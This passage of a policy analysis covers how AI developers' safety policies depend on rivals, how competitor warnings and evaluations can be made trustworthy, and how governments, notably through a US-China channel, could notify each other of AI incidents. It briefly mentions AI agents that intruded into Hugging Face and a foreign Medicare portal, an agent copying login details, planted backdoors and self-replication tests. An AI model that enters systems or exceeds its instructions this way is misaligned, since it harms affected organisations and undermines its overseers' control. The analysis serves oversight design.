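The rival may repair its model next month, which weakens this argument. If OpenAI has relaxed its safeguards by then, attackers can move to OpenAI's model instead. The requirement to stay more protective than the other developer also sets a low minimum. If three developers' safeguards rate 9, 8 and 2 on some scale, the first two developers could lower theirs to 3 and still satisfy it. The requirement not to raise the overall risk would prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether a change meets it.

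The framework also allows the same result in a less visible way. OpenAI's internal advisory group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient, and the framework does not require the public acknowledgement or the other conditions for that judgement.

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) found that the framework lets OpenAI's chief executive release more dangerous capabilities, especially if other developers do. The chief executive can reject the advisory group's recommendations or decide without it. They also found that the framework "demands" nothing, but that is a harsh test because no voluntary policy can compel the company that wrote it. Their stronger point is that the people who would benefit commercially from weaker safeguards also judge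 whether a rival's conduct justifies them.

The clause may not last, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI still applied the framework on 1 September, when it gave Astra the Critical rating in *Path to Astra*.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training if it couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) instead makes three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could fully automate Anthropic's research or dramatically speed up AI progress.

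| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay its own as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
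| Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

An alarm could release Anthropic from either of the first two promises. The first depends on Anthropic having a lead, so it would no longer apply if news came that a rival was about to build a highly capable model. The second requires strong evidence that all such rivals have good safeguards, so news that just one had poor safeguards would be enough to release Anthropic from it. If there were five such rivals and each had an independent 80% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all five did would be only 33%. Uncertainty would also release Anthropic, because neither promise applies without good evidence. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation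 it is in.

Anthropic's reason is that the total danger depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen and it would strongly consider pausing even if it hadn't promised to. The argument is reasonable when applied to a long pause, but it doesn't justify dropping a safeguard that takes little effort and protects users whatever a rival does.

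Both companies have accepted delays without assurance that rivals would do the same. OpenAI says its 2026 pause in training and evaluating its most capable models put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it makes such choices without knowing whether other developers apply comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks. These decisions suggest that neither company relaxes its safeguards at every opportunity, but they don't show what either would do if a rival were about to overtake it.

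The clauses strengthen the incentive to exaggerate. A company that raises an alarm about a competitor may both slow that competitor and gain a reason to relax its own safeguards. Someone independent should therefore confirm the alarm before a company uses it to justify relaxing safeguards, and the company should restore them once the competitor has fixed the problem.

### Making a competitor's warning trustworthy

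**A neutral coordinator** can ease the fear of retaliation by keeping the reporter's name from the accused developer, though the details of the report may still show who ran the test. The coordinator also has to be neutral in practice. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* recommends that NIST develop a common language for reports, or that a body outside government do so, such as Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute or the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum has the technical knowledge, but its members would set the terms for reports about one another.

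Kolt and colleagues would share safety information only with developers that contribute some themselves, to encourage companies to take part. But this could leave a developer that doesn't contribute unaware of a fault in its own system. Urgent warnings should be an exception, because that developer's customers need protection even if it shares nothing.

Reproducible tests make exaggeration easier to catch. A report should give the model version, the settings, the number of attempts and the scoring method, so that someone else can repeat the test. It should also list the tests that found nothing, because leaving them out can mislead readers even if nobody lies. If each test has a 5% chance of a false positive and the errors are independent, a company that runs seven tests on a harmless model and reports any positive has a 30% chance of raising a false alarm. Even if the seven tests would almost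 certainly catch a real danger, a reader who thought there was a 1% chance of one should raise that to only 3.2% after such a report.

Checking also reduces the expected profit from lying. Suppose a false alarm would bring a company $10 million and exposure would cost it $30 million, including the lost gain. Lying is then profitable on average only if the chance of exposure is below one in three. A coordinator that repeats half of all tests and can detect fabricated results among them would make lying unprofitable.

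A measure that only its owner can calculate doesn't allow such a check. OpenAI has published its models' progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and proposes basing common limits on capability partly on it. The figures come from the company's internal code, so outsiders can't verify them, and Pachocki acknowledges they are hard to compare between laboratories.

The only **cross-company evaluation** on a notable scale took place in the summer of 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed. They published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned overall as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in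 one test of factual accuracy, which limited their errors but also made them less useful.

Anthropic's praise for o3 went against its commercial interest, which makes it more credible than criticism would have been. But the exercise covered only public models, so a similar one in 2026 might have missed the internal agents that attacked Hugging Face. Two companies that test each other may also be lenient in the hope of getting the same treatment. With three or more companies, a coordinator could arrange them in a circle, with each testing the next, so that no two can trade favours directly.

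**Shared evaluators** see more than competitors do, but their contracts limit what they can say. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms for Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's four assessors. Apollo has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

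Apollo's access to staff is also restricted. If an OpenAI employee without prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects the arrangement to deepen. An employee who wants to raise a concern quietly would still have reason to hesitate.

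Anthropic promises more freedom to the external reviewers of its risk reports, who must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including concerns about Anthropic's conduct. Their income should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days, which is reasonable for a careful review but far too slow for an alert.

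An evaluator's contract should therefore have a separate rule for urgent danger that lets the evaluator tell a coordinator if the developer hasn't acted within a set time, or at once if lives are at risk. An evaluator that finds a weakness in one client's model should not tell another client how the first client trained that model, but it can run the same test on the second client's model. If the fault lies in the evaluator's own test environment, such as the one Irregular provided to Anthropic, the evaluator should warn every client that uses that environment. The evaluator should also disclose which developers pay it.

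**A right to answer** protects a developer from a mistaken or malicious report. The developer may know that the fault affected only an old version, or that the tester misread a log. NIST's workshop slides warn against reporting deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis, so a coordinator could ask for a short reply within a day and a full one later. In the first reply, the developer would say which claims it accepts, disputes or can't yet judge.

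The developer should not be able to delay the alert while it prepares its answer, because a 2.6% probability that the danger is real already justifies the quiet notice. A denial alone should change little, because the accused has as much reason to distort the truth as the accuser. If developers deny 90% of real dangers and 99% of false ones, a denial lowers the probability from 2.6% to 2.4%. Logs that an outsider can check are much stronger evidence. If such logs look clean in 10% of real cases and 90% of harmless ones, clean logs lower the probability to 0.3%, and the coordinator can call off the alert.

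## Notification between governments

Companies can ask a coordinator to repeat a test when they distrust a competitor's warning, but governments have no equivalent for warnings about AI from foreign rivals. Disease outbreaks and nuclear accidents raise a similar problem, and treaties on both specify what states must report, to whom and how fast.

### Diseases: a short list and four questions

The International Health Regulations, in their 2005 version, bind nearly every country. Each country has to keep a national focal point that the World Health Organization (WHO) can reach at any hour. The trigger has two parts. A country must always report a case of smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, SARS, or human influenza of a new subtype. For cholera, Ebola and several other diseases, and for any other event that might matter internationally, officials answer four questions:

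- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the country has to notify WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. It should assess urgent events within 48 hours, so WHO may be notified three days after the national authorities receive the first report. The country doesn't need to know the cause before notifying WHO.

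The questions cover dangers that could not be listed in advance. The previous regulations required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. When SARS appeared in southern China in November 2002, those regulations did not require China to report it, and China did not tell WHO about the outbreak until February 2003.

WHO can also act on unofficial reports. It asks the country concerned to verify them, and the country has 24 hours to send an initial reply or acknowledgement. On 31 December 2019, WHO staff found a public notice from Wuhan's health commission about cases of pneumonia. WHO asked China for information on 1 January and got it on 3 January, after the deadline. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the new coronavirus by about 3 January, but the genome did not become public until 11 January. The regulations provide no penalty for such delays.

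Prompt notice can also harm the country that gives it. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus to WHO on 24 November 2021, and within days dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. Such restrictions give governments a reason to delay future reports.

### Nuclear accidents: a release that may cross a border

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union did not announce the accident until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected radioactive contamination that morning. Five months later, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

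The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and has caused or may cause a release across a border that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The country whose facility or activity was involved must notify the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and, directly or through the IAEA, the states that are or may be physically affected. It must do so "forthwith", but the convention sets no deadline in hours. The notice gives the time, place and nature of the accident, and the country follows it with what it knows about the cause, the release and the weather. The cause may be "assumed or established", so the country cannot delay reporting until an investigation is finished.

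The convention covers accidents at civil facilities and at any reactor. Reporting other accidents, such as those involving nuclear weapons, is voluntary, though the five recognised nuclear-weapon states have said they intend to report them.

The threshold allows governments to stay silent about some accidents. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance produced in reactors. The IAEA asked its members about it, and none reported an accident that could explain the readings. Scientists later traced the cloud to the southern Urals and considered the Mayak reprocessing plant the most likely source, which Russia denied. The levels in other countries were too low to harm anyone's health, so even if Russia was responsible, it could argue that it had no duty to notify.

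### What carries over to AI

Combining a list with a short test would suit AI well. Governments could agree always to report a few events, such as an agent entering computer systems in the other country or the theft of a dangerous model's weights. For anything else, officials could ask whether the event is serious, whether it is unexpected, whether it may spread across borders, and whether the other country might mistake it for an attack. They would again send a notice if two of the answers were yes. The last question replaces the one about travel and trade because epidemics are seldom at risk of being mistaken for attacks, whereas a government that finds a foreign agent in its power company's network may well assume that a foreign government sent it.

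In the Medicare portal case, OpenAI knew of its agent's entry by 12 August. If it had told the US government at once, and the government had kept to the 48-hour and 24-hour limits, Australia would have heard by about 15 August instead of 10 September. Notice between governments would also have given Australia another way to learn of the entry when OpenAI's email to the affected agency went to the wrong inbox.

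Neither treaty relies entirely on governments being honest. A government that hides a reactor fire or an outbreak can expect others to find out, because radiation sets off monitors in neighbouring countries and patients travel. Others are much less likely to find out about a dangerous test result, or an incident that stayed inside one developer's computers. Even an intrusion abroad can go unnoticed for months, as Australia's did.

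Some AI activity is visible from outside a country. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that most AI chips sit in relatively few large data centres, and that a secret programme would struggle to recruit top researchers unnoticed. These signs indicate that a country is training a large model, but not what the model can do. They also disappear after training, because a model that took 10,000 chips or more to train can run on a few.

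The end of an alert is also hard to confirm. IAWN's cancellation of the asteroid warning was credible because any observatory could check it. If a government reports that a developer has deleted a dangerous model, a rival government has no comparable way to verify this. As Barnett points out, the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, so anyone with access could have kept a copy.

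Secrecy also has a strategic purpose. If a government notifies a rival that a model can find serious flaws in power-grid software, the rival learns that such a model is possible and who has it. According to Zhang and colleagues, the Chinese developer DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills without publishing the results. The nuclear convention suggests a workable division, in which governments must report incidents that may affect the other country but may choose whether to report capabilities. An incident notice can list the affected systems and the network traffic to look for without describing the model. But this division would not require governments to share the earliest warnings, which come from capability tests.

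Both treaties also rely on an international body that can pass on a report without the recipient taking it as an accusation from a rival. AI has no such body, and the two leading AI powers disagree about whether it should have one. China wants the United Nations to have a central role in AI governance, as a foreign ministry spokesman said in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The United States left WHO in January 2026, and President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A direct channel between the two governments is therefore more likely for now than an international body.

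### The US–China incident channel

On 25 September 2026, at the end of President Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a dialogue with China on AI's risks and benefits, as well as a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. China confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' texts, which differ slightly. Later statements added further differences.

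| | US account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Super intelligence (SI), a term the White House said both leaders had agreed to use | AI |
| What the channel covers | SI incidents, later described as serious incidents | AI incidents |
| Next session of the dialogue | By November | In November |
| Military use, after the leaders met again on 19 November | Both agreed that people must be involved in any major military action | The published account has only a general call to keep AI under human control |

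The White House's claim about the name comes from AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The difference in names matters little, since the US government uses SI to mean AI. The difference over the military agreement is more serious. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agreement on television, but VOA found no mention of it in any written statement from the talks. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, mentions neither that agreement nor the incident channel. If the two sides can't produce matching accounts of a planned meeting, they may find it even harder to agree on the facts of an incident while it is happening.

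Neither text defines an incident, and the two countries' domestic documents do not provide a shared definition. The US practices of October 2026 exclude a model with a deliberately planted weakness from their definition of a control incident. Zhang and colleagues describe Chinese guidelines of September 2025 that sort incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, and that cover model tampering and planted backdoors. Neither domestic document governs the channel, but officials trained on them could disagree about whether an event calls for a notice.

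In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026), it would cover serious incidents involving each country's own models. This suggests that each government would report on its own country's models, and it is unclear whether the United States could use the channel to warn China about a Chinese model. A week later, the same outlet's *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that it was unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

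The dialogue is part of the two countries' trade talks. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead both, and they held the dialogue's first session in September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. This gives the dialogue senior attention but also ties it to disputes over tariffs and chips. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. An incident channel is most useful when relations are bad, so it should keep working if the trade talks break down.

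It is unclear whether the November session took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, gave the session's date as 27 November. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. By early December neither government appeared to have announced that it had happened or that the channel was working. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) had reported September's exchange while the trade talks were still going on, so the lack of a similar report is some evidence of a delay, though the two sides may have met quietly.

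### A notice that stopped at the wrong desk

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. It was larger than earlier research rockets launched there and climbed to about 1,450 km. On Russian early-warning radar, it looked like a missile from a US submarine. The alarm went up the chain of command and activated the briefcase President Yeltsin could have used to authorise a nuclear strike. Within minutes, officers could see that the rocket was not heading for Russia. It fell into the sea near Svalbard about 24 minutes after launch.

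Norway had informed Russia and other countries of the launch weeks in advance. The notice reached the Russian government but not the radar crew, and it reportedly gave a window of several weeks instead of an exact time. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used the nuclear briefcase for the first time. Some specialists doubt that anyone in Moscow seriously considered a strike, but the notice failed whether or not anyone did.

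Like Norway, a government that sent an AI alert to a foreign ministry could meet the requirements of diplomatic custom, but the alert might still not reach its final recipient. If delivery takes four handoffs and each succeeds 90% of the time, the alert reaches the last office only 66% of the time. Without a reply from that office, the sender can't tell whether it arrived.

### Contacts, replies and drills

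A government should therefore send an AI notice to a named team that is on duty at all hours and can reach the people who run the affected systems. Both treaties already require such contact points. Bessent and He are too senior for this role, but the team should be able to reach them at any hour. For AI, each government also needs a duty officer at every major developer, because the developer holds the logs.

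The recipient should acknowledge the notice within an hour or so, and report within a day who has received it and what they have checked. The recipient needn't accept the sender's account in the first reply. If no reply comes, the sender tries a second contact agreed in advance.

Drills test whether a notification system works. The IAEA regularly checks that national contact points answer, and runs larger exercises, lasting more than a day, that simulate a severe accident. The United States and China could begin with a monthly test message and a simulated incident twice a year. They have had trouble with much simpler communication. In February 2023, after a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary requested a call with his Chinese counterpart, who declined. In *Before the first AI crisis*, a commentary on the planned channel, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that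 the two governments need a habit of talking before the first crisis. Routine messages would help build that habit, because answering a call would no longer look like a concession.

Governments should normally make technical contact before assigning blame in public. Suppose a hospital in one country finds an agent in its network and traces it to a developer in another. The first message should give the times, the affected systems and the evidence, ask whether the developer recognises the activity, and make no claim about intent. If the agent strayed by accident, the developer may be able to stop it within hours, whereas a public accusation would lead the developer's government to defend it before anyone had checked the logs. The hospital's government can still tell its own citizens at once what to protect, without saying who is to blame. It should also set a deadline, perhaps two days, after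 which it may speak publicly if it has had no useful answer.

The two governments are still some way from this practice. On 20 November, the day after the leaders met, Bessent told a television interviewer that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He may be right, and governments have no duty to keep quiet about deliberate attacks. But if US officials mix such accusations with technical notices, Chinese officials will have trouble telling the two apart.

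### How low the threshold should be between rivals

The cost-loss rule favours a very low threshold for a quiet notice, but it has so far left out the chance that the recipient reads the notice as an accusation, or uses it as a pretext for sanctions or retaliation. Let *q* be that chance and *K* the resulting cost. The notice is then worth sending when

*p* > (*C* + *qK*)/*L*.

Suppose the coordinator's agent may have copied login details from organisations in a rival country. As before, the notice costs $20,000 and would avert a $3 million loss, counting harm in both countries, so the threshold would normally be 0.67%. If sending the notice also carries a 5% chance of retaliation costing $10 million, the threshold rises to 17%, and the 13.9% probability after the monitor's flag would be too low to justify a notice.

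Not sending a notice is also risky. If the danger is real, the rival may discover the agent on its own and mistake it for a deliberate attack. Suppose the chance of this is 30%, it would also cost $10 million, and a notice would prevent it. The notice then averts $6 million, the threshold falls to 8.7%, and sending it is worthwhile again. If regular use of the channel also cuts the chance of retaliation from 5% to 0.1%, the threshold drops to 0.5%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how making notices routine can matter more than improving the evidence in them.

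A low threshold for notification has drawbacks that the formula doesn't include. A government could send false or exaggerated warnings to slow a rival's developers or to learn how the rival responds. It could also send a notice that falsely blames a deliberate intrusion on an AI agent that had exceeded its instructions.

An agreement can limit these drawbacks by keeping the lowest level of notice narrow. The sender would only ask the recipient to check certain systems, without admitting fault or accusing anyone. The EU's code of practice already applies this principle to developers' incident reports. The recipient could still investigate and hold the sender responsible for what it found, so using a notice as a false alibi would gain the sender little. A request to halt a model, or a call between leaders, would need much stronger evidence and a separate decision.

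Compulsory reporting has support in China too. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that AI could adopt mandatory incident reports like those in civil aviation, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. He did not propose sending the reports abroad, but a government can't warn others about incidents that its own developers haven't reported.
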